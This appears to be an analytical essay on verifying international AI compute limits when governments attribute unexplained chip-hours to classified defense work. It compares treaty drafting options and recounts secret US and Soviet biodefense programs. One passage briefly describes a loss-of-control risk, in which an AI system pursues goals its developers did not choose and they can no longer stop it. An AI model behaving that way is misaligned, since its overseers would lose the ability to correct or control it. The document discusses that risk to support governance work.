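# Classified Military and Intelligence Work as an Explanation for AI Compute Under International Agreements

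## Compute declarations and the problem of secret defense work

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a new AI system. They would also require each state to file a compute declaration, which is a report of the AI chips under its jurisdiction and the work those chips did. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, and much of that work is secret. No agreement of this kind is in force, but under one, inspectors would have to decide what to do when a state cited military secrecy and refused to describe some of this work.

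Suppose a state has declared a data center with 20,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. In thirty days those chips can supply 14.4 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Electricity meters on the servers show that nearly all of the chips ran nearly all of the time. The commercial and scientific work the state declared for the month should have taken about 12 million chip-hours. The inspecting body, which might be an international organization or a rival state, asks about the other 2.4 million. The government answers that its defense ministry used them for permitted work and that the details are classified.

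Those 2.4 million chip-hours are unexplained compute, and the government accounts for them with a classified-use claim. The claim may well be true, but the inspectors have no obvious way to check it.

### What the limits count

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it takes. Chips differ in speed, so proposals convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100 performs at most 990 trillion FLOP per second in the common 16-bit number format, and about twice that in a coarser 8-bit format.

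Running a finished model is called inference. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the chips do a great deal of arithmetic but do not change the model's parameters. The same chips can be used for both training and inference, so counting them does not show what a state has been doing with them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather limit AI training by the abilities of the resulting system, but nobody can predict those with confidence before training, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits compute instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, compares the practicality of regulating compute with that of regulating other inputs. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no physical space, and electricity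 leaves a large footprint but has too many other uses. High-end AI chips are bulky in the quantities that matter and fairly specialized. They also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. It also compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, all of which rely on control of hardware and five of which include reporting of how chips are used.

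Training compute is an imperfect measure of an AI model's abilities, and it is becoming less reliable. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer at inference, without a new training run to count.

### The MIRI draft

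The draft by Scher and colleagues is a useful example because it spells out its rules article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No state has adopted the proposal, dated November 2025, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. Actual diplomacy has produced much less, and neither of two 2026 agreements between the United States and China limits compute. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though according to Udinmwen (2026),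 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how this will work.

The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must both approve it in writing.
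- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.

A second set of rules requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost around $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state must submit a register of these clusters that lists the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Operators may also have to declare the workloads they run, and inspectors may have some of those workloads rerun to check that the declarations are accurate.

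The number 16 has some basis in how long training would take. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running in 8-bit format at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore cross the reporting threshold unnoticed, but a banned run would be very slow.

A data center with 20,000 chips can provide in 14 hours the roughly 280,000 chip-hours that 16 chips provide in two years. The 2.4 million chip-hours in the invented case would be enough for roughly 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the threshold for the ban. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a gap of one-sixth in a month's accounts could hide the training of two such models.

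### Four things inspectors must check

Baker and colleagues break the job of verification into four checks. If all four succeed, it follows that the state has made no large-scale use of AI compute that breaks the rules. (By "large-scale" they mean thousands of high-end chips running for months, a much coarser net than MIRI's 16 chips. The missing hours in the example equal about 1,700 chips running for two months, near the bottom of that range.)

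| Check | What inspectors need | Effect of a classified-use claim |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are reported accurately | A description of the work, to compare with records or rerun | The word "classified" describes no work, so there is nothing to compare |
| Declared uses follow the rules | Tests on the models, data and code, preferably through equipment that keeps them confidential | Inspectors have nothing to test |
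| Declared clusters have no hidden uses | Declared work that adds up to the measured chip use | The total stays short |
| No clusters are hidden | Chip registers, satellite images, intelligence, informants | None at a declared site, but serious if the state closes a whole building to inspectors |

The invented case begins with the search for hidden uses of a declared cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the method, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In one version that Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors read the total from meters and work out how much of it the declared work explains:

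chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

The calculation is uncertain because it depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves. Utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task and the programmers' skill. If the inspectors assumed 50 percent when they credited the state with 12 million chip-hours, but the true figure was 42 percent, the declared work filled the whole month and no chip-hours are missing. A gap in the accounts therefore does not prove concealment, because inefficient software could also explain it. Inspectors can test that explanation by rerunning part of the declared work on similar chips.

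The government in the example instead concedes that the chips did other work and declines to describe it. Better instruments are of limited help against such a refusal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which builds on the RAND checks, proposes that inspectors record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data center. The operator must later show, on request, that its declared workloads match the fingerprints. Claiming classified use means refusing to show this for part of the traffic. The inspectors would know exactly which traffic lacked an explanation, but not what it was.

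The meters still record the number of chip-hours, which sets an upper limit on the size of any secret training run.

The claim of secret defense work also doesn't affect the search for hidden clusters, because the data center is on the register. That search is already difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimates that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. If a state could also end an inquiry into an undeclared site by calling it a secret military installation, all four checks would fail together.

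Claims of classified use become a problem when an agreement limits what states do with their chips, as the MIRI draft does. Baker and colleagues point out that a simple cap on how many chips each state may own requires only a search for hidden clusters. Under such a cap, it would not matter what the defense ministry did with its share.

### Three statements in one claim

"It was classified defense work" sounds like a single assertion. It contains three:

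1. A defense or intelligence body used the chips.
2. The agreement permitted the work.
3. The details of the work must stay secret.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and different evidence bears on each. Contracts, budgets and the data center's customer records can show who used the chips. The records have to tie the ministry to these particular hours, not just show that it is a customer, because, as Daley observes, one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs at the same time.

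Whether the agreement permitted the work depends on what was computed. Under the MIRI draft, it depends largely on the amount of computation, since the limits on training bind governments as well as companies. The draft even presumes that unauthorized development beyond those limits aims at superintelligence. A defense ministry that secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could truthfully say that it had used the chips, and probably that the work required secrecy, but it would still have broken the agreement. A secret run of 10^23 FLOP would also break it, because the state had to report the run in advance. Without prior approval, a ministry could run existing models, do computing unrelated to AI, or train models below 10^22 FLOP. A training run of 10^22 FLOP would occupy all 20,000 chips for about eight minutes.

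These limits could change. Scher and colleagues left the use of existing models largely free because, in August 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. Models have improved considerably since then, and negotiators today would have to reassess this. An agreement might also permit some work because of its purpose, as the chemical and biological weapons treaties do for research on protection. Inspectors would then need to know something about the work's purpose as well as its size, and purpose is harder to determine and more sensitive to reveal.

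A state whose work is legitimately secret may still hide more than it needs to. An intelligence agency that uses an existing model to translate intercepted messages has good reason to hide the messages, and perhaps the languages, but it loses much less by disclosing that its chips ran only inference, not training. Outsiders may also be able to check that claim, because training with 2025 methods moves far more data between chips than inference does. The MIRI draft makes some room for partial secrecy by allowing less intrusive inspection at facilities sensitive for national security.

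The first and third statements do not support the second, though it is easy to assume they do. Even if the army was the user and the army has secrets, the work may not have been allowed.

### Why honest and dishonest states give the same answer

A government that complies with the agreement may still have secrets to keep from its rivals. Daley lists what a monitor could learn while checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold: how quickly the country could gather chips for an urgent project, where its supply is weak, and which sites do work for the armed forces or the intelligence services. Even totals alone may reveal something if the country reports them every month, since a rival can combine them with satellite images and hiring records. The government must also consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from data that the rival stores now. In *Verification for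 International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that treaties may have to govern even those uses.

A cheating government has simpler reasons to claim classified use. The claim is easy to make, can explain a gap of any size, and provides a respectable reason to refuse the access that would expose the cheating. Harack and colleagues design their verification schemes against a state that follows the procedures only to the extent that it expects to be caught breaking them. A classified-use claim that nobody can test is close to ideal for such a state.

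Inspectors learn very little from a government's claim, by itself, that its compute is used for secret defense work. Suppose that before asking, they put the chance of a banned training run at one in ten and otherwise expected to find permitted secret work. If a guilty government and an innocent one would both claim secrecy, the chance is still one in ten after inspectors hear the claim. To change that estimate, they need something that an innocent government could supply more easily than a guilty one.

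No blanket rule for classified-use claims would solve the inspectors' problem. If they treated every such claim as a violation, they would punish states for ordinary intelligence work, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with substantial militaries will join only an agreement that suits their national security interests. Demanding ever more access also causes problems. Daley argues that fear of espionage leads states to restrict what they show, which leaves more doubt and leads the other side to demand more. Accepting every claim, however, would let a government hide a banned training run by recording the chips in its defense ministry's name. Baker and colleagues reason that a state intent on cheating will pick whichever check it is least likely to fail, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part.

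## Deciding which defense work an agreement permits

In the invented case, the government says that its defense ministry used 2.4 million chip-hours for permitted work. What "permitted" means, and whether anyone can check it, depends on how the agreement treats defense. Its negotiators would have four main choices:

1. Exclude national security, so that the rules do not cover military and intelligence work at all.
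2. Allow no exception, so that armed forces face the same limits and the same inspections as everyone else.
3. Permit defense work that serves certain listed purposes.
4. Apply the same limits to everyone, but inspect sensitive sites differently.

### Leaving national security out

European AI law already does this. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September of that year. Article 3 of this *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* contains three exclusions:

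- A state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The treaty adds the understanding that such activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions.
- The treaty does not cover research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
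- "Matters relating to national defence" fall outside the treaty, with no conditions.

The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty traces the unconditional defense exclusion to the organization's founding statute, which keeps national defense out of all its work. The report reads the national-security exclusion fairly narrowly. The treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary police work, as long as national security is not at stake.

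*Article 2* of the EU AI Act draws a similar line. The Act does not apply to AI systems insofar as someone markets, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government agency or a private company does the work. The exclusion also covers systems from outside the EU market if their output serves only those purposes within the EU. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the 2024 wording of the military exclusion.

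The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for purposes such as defense. Under *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, a supplier that offers one system for both military and civilian purposes must follow the law, but the law doesn't apply to the army's military use of that system. If someone later uses a military system for policing or humanitarian work, the law applies to it from then on.

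Critics think governments can stretch these exclusions too easily. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the treaty's national-security paragraph as a blanket exemption, and SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* objects that in tense times a state can define almost anything as national security. Under European Commission guidelines, which eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarizes, the AI Act's exclusions should be read narrowly. But Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the EU's Court of Justice distinguishes threats to national security from threats to public security mainly by how severe and immediate they are. A developer can hardly apply that test before putting a system on the market.

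Vogiatzoglou also notes that in 2020 the court limited the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. The AI Act's version extends to private companies, which arguably contradicts the court. The difference would matter a great deal for compute because most data centers are private, and an exclusion modeled on the AI Act's would cover defense work done under contract in a commercial data center.

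A law that protects rights can still be useful despite a gap like this. Other law covers part of the gap. The Council of Europe lists several human rights treaties that still bind states when they act for national security. The rest of the law also still helps people, such as patients whose hospital has to test its AI for bias.

A limit on training compute has neither advantage. If a defense ministry were exempt, no other treaty would restrict what it trained, and one state's restraint is worth little to its rivals if the rivals' armed forces can ignore the limit. Scher and colleagues consider it intolerable for anyone, anywhere, to create superintelligence even once. The research exclusions in both European laws would also be a problem, because they mostly exempt AI systems until the systems are ready for use, and a training limit has to apply before then.

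The best argument for excluding national security work from an agreement is that governments would sign it. They have accepted such exclusions before, and no foreign inspector would have to enter a secret site. But any government could then move its largest training runs into its defense ministry, and inspectors would have no right to ask about the 2.4 million chip-hours. Such an agreement might still achieve something if the aim were only to slow competition among companies.

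### Allowing no exception

The second choice would hold military computing to the same rules as civilian computing, so states could not use a military exemption to hide prohibited work. Every chip cluster above the size limit would have to be in a declared facility, every large training run would face the same ban, and inspectors would have the same access to an army's data center as to a bank's. Armed forces could still use AI within the limits, but they could not refuse an inspection because the work is classified.

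The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), which took effect in 1997, has some of this strictness. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaty prohibits, and no clause suspends the promise in a security emergency. A state that believes it needs chemical weapons has to withdraw. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), the state must give notice and name the extraordinary events that have put its supreme interests at risk. The other members then know that it is leaving, whereas they might not know if it could invoke a secret exception and stay.

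The main objection is that military powers would probably refuse to join, or would join and keep some computers off the register. Uniform inspection would also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that some military and intelligence data centers exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents although their work is unrelated to AI. Supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions are one example. A government could accept a limit on AI training and still refuse to give a rival's inspectors the same access to those machines as to a commercial cloud provider's.

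### Permitting listed purposes

The chemical and biological weapons treaties offer a compromise. Both use a purpose test, under which the same material is lawful or unlawful depending on what it is for.

The chemical treaty needs such a rule because chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses. Its definition of a toxic chemical is very broad. It covers anything whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Article II, which the OPCW publishes as the organization that implements the treaty, then sorts these chemicals in three steps:

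1. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless an exception applies.
2. The exception applies only if the state intends the chemical for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit.
3. Even then, the types and quantities must be consistent with that purpose.

Suppose a state makes 50 grams of nerve agent and says it needs them to test gas masks. The purpose is allowed and the amount is plausible. If it makes ten tonnes and gives the same explanation, the nerve agent is a chemical weapon, because no gas-mask program needs that much. Inspectors do not have to prove that officials lied about their intentions. As NACWC explains, the objective part of the definition, which here is the test of quantity, protects against abuse of the part about intent.

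The treaty also spells out the purposes that it allows. Industry, farming, research and medicine are on the list, as is law enforcement, including riot control. Two entries concern defense, and the treaty keeps them apart:

- Protective purposes are those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons". Testing gas masks belongs here.
- Other military purposes are allowed if they have no connection with the use of chemical weapons and do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. Hydrazine, a rocket fuel, is poisonous, but armed forces burn it for thrust.

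The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a shorter test. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example by developing vaccines. The test depends on whether a justification exists for what the state holds, rather than on what the state intends. It doesn't separately allow other military uses, presumably because armies have little use for germs except as weapons.

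A list of permitted purposes is easier for armed forces to accept than a flat ban, and more precise than an exclusion for everything connected with national security. Article VI of the chemical treaty gives each state the right to use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but also requires it to open the listed chemicals and related facilities to verification. The treaty sets fixed quantity caps for the most dangerous chemicals. The biological treaty has no caps or inspectors, and states have since run secret biodefense projects under its protective exception.

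A purpose test is weak because outsiders cannot see a purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by letting inspectors check the types and quantities of chemicals, which works well when defense needs grams and attack needs tonnes. Defensive and offensive AI work do not differ so clearly in how much compute they need.

### Applying a purpose test to AI

An agreement on AI could copy the three steps of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Training above a certain number of FLOP would be unlawful by default. A state could claim a permitted purpose, and the type of model and the amount of compute would have to fit that purpose.

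An exception for protective work is harder to apply to AI than to chemical weapons. A laboratory can test gas masks with an amount of nerve agent that would be useless in a war, but there is no equivalent amount of an AI model. To learn how to stop models that are very good at breaking into computer networks, a defense laboratory needs a model with that ability, and once it is trained, the armed forces can copy it and use it for attacks. A much smaller model would be safer, but it might teach the laboratory little. Scher and colleagues report that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, which makes them poor substitutes for the models that a defender worries about.

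Most military AI doesn't depend on the property that the agreement is meant to guard against, which in the MIRI draft is a general ability to outthink people. Examples include programs that schedule supply trucks, find vehicles in satellite images or filter radar signals. A clause permitting military AI that doesn't rely on this property would cover a great deal of ordinary defense work.

The comparison fails for general-purpose models. Hydrazine's toxicity adds nothing to its thrust, and an army would switch to a harmless fuel that performed equally well. But intelligence analysts value a general model for its ability to read, reason and plan across many subjects, which is the same ability the agreement would restrict. A state could train such a model for intelligence analysis, describe the purpose truthfully, and end up with a system that can also write malicious software or do AI research.

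The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however its developer markets it (quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). Under a definition of this kind, calling a model an intelligence-analysis tool would not make it a narrow one. According to Vogiatzoglou, military and civilian purposes are also hard to separate because useful AI typically starts with commercial providers and moves into military systems later.

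Purpose matters even less if the danger is loss of control, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not choose and they can no longer stop it. Scher and colleagues argue that this could happen by accident, because a model may have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. They therefore want an agreement strong enough to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence unintentionally, and their draft bans activities that materially advance toward it, whatever the developer's purpose. On this view, a training run for missile defense is as dangerous as one for conquest if both produce the same model.

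Someone who doubts that AI could escape control, and mainly fears that governments will use it to attack each other, has more reason to ask what the work is for. Even then, the answer would be reliable only until the government changed its mind. A state could switch a general model from defense to offense just by changing its instructions, whereas it would have to build a factory to turn a defensive stock of 50 grams of nerve agent into an arsenal.

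Inspectors can sometimes recognize a narrow system without knowing anyone's intentions. If a navy trains a model from scratch on nothing but sonar recordings, the model may become very good at identifying submarines, but it will not learn to write software or persuade people, because nothing in the data would teach it to. This conclusion is safer if the training uses only a modest amount of compute. The MIRI draft makes a similar distinction by permitting research on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", such as medical diagnosis and robotics for particular tasks. Its examples do not include defense, but a sonar model would seem to qualify.

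*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesizes that additional compute is more closely tied to specific risks in military applications than in AI generally. If so, this reply would be stronger, because negotiators could set separate compute limits for particular kinds of military system without holding back civilian AI. The paper leaves the hypothesis to be confirmed by future research, so it is too early to base a treaty on it.

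The reply works best for models trained from scratch. An intelligence agency could instead train an existing general model a little further on intercepted messages. The new data and added compute would look like those of a narrow model, but the finished model would keep most of its general abilities. Inspectors would have to know which model the agency started with.

Inspectors would also have to learn something about the training data, which may be the most secret part of the project. Sonar recordings, for example, reveal what a navy can hear. If inspectors can examine the data and measure the compute, knowing the stated purpose adds little. For AI, the objective half of the chemical treaty's test is therefore much more useful than the half about intent.

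### The same limits with different inspections

The fourth choice is to apply the same FLOP limits to armed forces and companies, whatever a training run is for. Secrecy affects only which methods inspectors use.

Scher and colleagues take this approach in Article VII of their draft. Inspections of sensitive sites might rely more on automated equipment and give foreign inspectors less physical access, and inspectors who did enter would follow stricter security rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but the draft would still require some, because inspectors need to establish that these sites are not being used for dangerous AI work.

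A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a rule based on purpose. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both militaries kept testing weapons, and the cap applied regardless of what a warhead was for. A FLOP limit would likewise let a ministry keep its reasons secret. Scher and Thiergart add that some computers could be exempt from monitoring because they have too few chips, or the wrong type, for a large training run. This would exempt some military equipment, but it could become unsafe if training across many small clusters improves.

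The approach leaves some disputes over secrets. Under the MIRI draft, a ministry that wants to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must give inspectors supervised access to all of its training data. Scher and colleagues expect some of this data to be classified. The draft requires access logs and protection against copying, and forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices. If the ministry still withholds too much, the agreement's technical body may refuse the training run.

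Baker and colleagues have reason to think that the same verification tools could serve many different agreements, including ones with military limits. Whatever the rule, inspectors mostly need to identify the models, data and code that a state used so they can test them. If an agreement later replaced its FLOP limits with limits on dangerous abilities, inspectors could keep using some of the same tools.

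The most serious objection is that a state planning a banned training run would choose a site that qualified for lighter inspection. Scher and colleagues raise a separate concern that states may regard unequal inspections as unfair. A country with foreign inspectors in every hall of its commercial data centers might resent another country's largest cluster getting lighter inspection because it was on a military site.

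Article IV of the draft also lets its technical body authorize exceptions, called "carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. A carveout can allow training even above 10^24 FLOP, under the technical body's oversight, or make approval the default for smaller runs that need permission. The article doesn't mention defense, but it doesn't rule out a defense project either, since "other activities deemed safe" is an open category.

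Unlike a national-security exclusion, this power does not let a state grant itself an exception. The director-general has to judge the activity safe, and the United States and China, the initial members of the governing council, can each veto the decision. This is a strong check on either country acting alone, but a weaker one if the two agree not to veto each other's military projects. Other states would have no veto unless they joined the council.

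### Three projects under two clauses

The wording of an exception decides how much a classified-use claim can cover. Below are two invented clauses, both meant for an agreement with the MIRI draft's thresholds. The loose one could read:

> A Party may exceed the training limits in this Agreement for protective, defensive or other national-security purposes.

This purpose test lacks the chemical treaty's third step, because it doesn't require the type of model or the amount of compute to fit the purpose. It also leaves open who decides whether a purpose qualifies. Adding the words "that the Party considers necessary" would make it a self-judging clause, which a state may invoke based on its own assessment of its security interests.

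The tight clause is longer:

> (1) The training limits in this Agreement apply to defense and intelligence work. (2) The technical body may authorize a defense training run above 10^24 FLOP only if it does so in advance, the model is trained from scratch for one stated application, and the training data and compute fit that application. (3) All AI chips used for defense remain subject to verification by methods agreed for sensitive sites.

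Now suppose that the defense ministry in the invented case wants to carry out three projects:

| Project | Training compute | Loose clause | Tight clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The navy trains a model on sonar recordings to identify submarines | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | Allowed if the navy reports it first and inspectors approve |
| An intelligence agency trains a general language model to analyze intercepted messages | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Allowed | Banned, because the model is general |
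| A defense laboratory trains a model to break into networks, so that it can improve their protection | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Allowed | Needs authorization and would probably not get it, because such a model learns from a wide range of text and code |

The loose clause treats all three alike. A government could get the general model without lying, since analyzing intercepted messages is a national-security purpose. The tight clause allows the sonar project only if the government shows inspectors the recordings. It denies the intelligence agency a new model, although the agency could still run an existing one.

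The network project is the hardest to refuse. The laboratory may sincerely want to protect hospitals and power stations, and states outside the agreement might already be training similar models for attack. Under the tight clause as it stands, the laboratory would have to work with existing models. Negotiators who found this too restrictive could add defensive testing to the activities that the technical body may authorize, much as the MIRI draft does with safety evaluations, but they would have to accept that the resulting model could also be used to attack.

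At the speed assumed earlier for the invented data center, the three projects would take about 2.0 million chip-hours in total, which is less than the 2.4 million that the government has not explained. Under the loose clause, the ministry could have completed all three and truthfully described the work as permitted. Under the tight clause, the ministry could keep most of its reasons secret, but inspectors would need to know whether any training run had crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the ministry had obtained approval first.

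## What happened when a protective exception had no limits or inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has relied on a purpose test since it entered into force in 1975, but it has no quantity caps or inspectors and does not define protective work. It also has no international organization to carry it out, only a support unit of four people for 189 member states, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or take a complaint to the UN Security Council.

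### Three secret American projects

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had been secretly working through the steps an attacker would take to build a germ arsenal. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described two finished projects and a third that was still a plan.

The CIA ran the first, Clear Vision. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet-designed bomblets, small bombs that release germs in a fine mist. In 1997 it set out to learn how much damage they could do. Its spies failed to obtain one, so the agency built a copy. Battelle, a military contractor, ran two sets of tests to see how the copy spread its contents in different atmospheric conditions. The tests used a simulant, a harmless substance that behaves like a weapon germ. The copy lacked a fuse and other parts of a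 working bomb. CIA lawyers concluded that the treaty allowed the work because its intent was defensive.

The White House learned of Clear Vision only after it had started. A White House lawyer led a review by several departments, which sided with the CIA. When officials debated the question again after the tests, they could not agree.

The second project was a small germ factory in the Nevada desert, built from equipment that anyone could buy. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) identifies it as Project Bacchus, built by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Officials wanted to show how easily a terrorist could make germs by the pound, and to learn what signs would reveal such a plant. The factory produced only simulants, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held on the day of the *Times* report. Officials defended Bacchus, like the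 other projects, on the general ground that the treaty permits protective research. The Pentagon had not told the White House about the factory.

Project Jefferson was a broad effort by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, begun in 1997, to avoid surprises in germ and chemical warfare. Much of the work was reading the literature and consulting experts, but a plan to make a new strain of anthrax was controversial. Russian scientists had put genes from a food-poisoning bacterium into the anthrax microbe, and in 1997 they published evidence that the result could defeat Russia's anthrax vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate its soldiers with a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would work against the new strain. It asked Russia for a sample, which Russia promised but never sent, and in 2001 the Pentagon drew up plans to make the strain itself.

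Pentagon lawyers approved the plan, reasoning that the treaty allows small amounts of an agent for testing defenses. When a reporter asked how much anthrax that meant, the Pentagon's spokesperson, Victoria Clarke, had no figure, and the treaty doesn't set one. The agency had not yet made any of the strain.

Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for stricter rules, writes that the United States declared none of these activities in its yearly reports to other treaty members. Officials seem to have assumed that only the Pentagon's official biodefense program counted, although the CIA and several other agencies were also doing biodefense work by then.

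### The dispute over what the treaty allows

The critics' legal argument depends on Article I treating germs and toxins differently from hardware. It allows germs and toxins for protective purposes. But, as Rosenberg points out, it has no such exception to its ban on weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war.

The CIA could reply that it did not design its bomblet for hostile purposes, but Rosenberg and several arms-control groups argue that "designed" describes the object, not the builder's plans. Inside the government, a State Department official took much the same view and argued that the ban covered even a partial model of a germ bomb. Reading "designed" this way seems better, because if a defensive motive were enough, a state could build complete germ bombs and call them test equipment. It is less clear that a device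 without a fuse is already a weapon.

That argument applies only to Clear Vision, because the other two projects did not involve a delivery device. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* considered both Pentagon projects permissible as defensive research, but reported that many experts thought the secret experiments violated at least the spirit of the treaty. Even former government arms control officials disagreed with one another. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* recounts that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the administration's reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, told the *Times* that the research was "foolish, but not illegal".

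Defenders of the projects said that nobody can prepare for a weapon without understanding it. Rosenberg answers that attackers could engineer far too many new germs for anyone to guess the right one in advance, so general measures such as detection and decontamination are a better investment. This argument is weak against the anthrax plan, because Russian scientists had already described the strain in a journal and the Pentagon had a specific question about a vaccine in use. It is stronger against the bomblet tests, which Rosenberg doubts could change how a country defends itself, since it should assume the worst about such an attack anyway.

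The projects looked bad from outside, whether or not they were legal. Former Clinton officials conceded to Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had worked on a germ bomb, a germ factory and more potent anthrax at the same time. A European official told Brugger that the revelations would make it easier for other states to pass off their own work as "legitimate biodefense".

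According to Clarke, the projects were secret so that hostile countries would learn as little as possible about American defenses. But when a reporter asked about the newspaper story, Clarke did not think the published details had harmed the program. The government could probably have declared that the projects existed while keeping their results secret, roughly as Rosenberg recommends.

Secrecy also weakened the government's own checks. President Clinton took a strong interest in germ weapons, but former officials told the *Times* that nobody had briefed him on these programs. An American diplomat could have assured another country in good faith that all US biodefense work was permitted, without knowing what the work was.

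### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union also joined the treaty, then greatly expanded its weapons program. The biologist Matthew Meselson wrote in The New York Review of Books that the program grew after the treaty made it illegal. Miller and colleagues describe whole cities devoted to the program and tens of thousands of employees, who turned anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons. The Soviet government maintained that its work was defensive, as Iraq did when it began building its own germ arsenal in the late 1980s.

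Two kinds of cover protected the Soviet biological weapons program. Many of its institutes belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that also developed vaccines and drugs. A vaccine institute has legitimate uses for dangerous strains, fermenters and animal tests, so even an accurate report of its contents would not have established its purpose. Other work was done in military laboratories closed to foreigners.

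In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed roughly a hundred civilians, by Rosenberg's figure. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but it had no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

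American intelligence agencies never fully believed the Soviet denials, but they did not learn the full extent of the program until scientists and officials defected and described it.

### What the biodefense form asks

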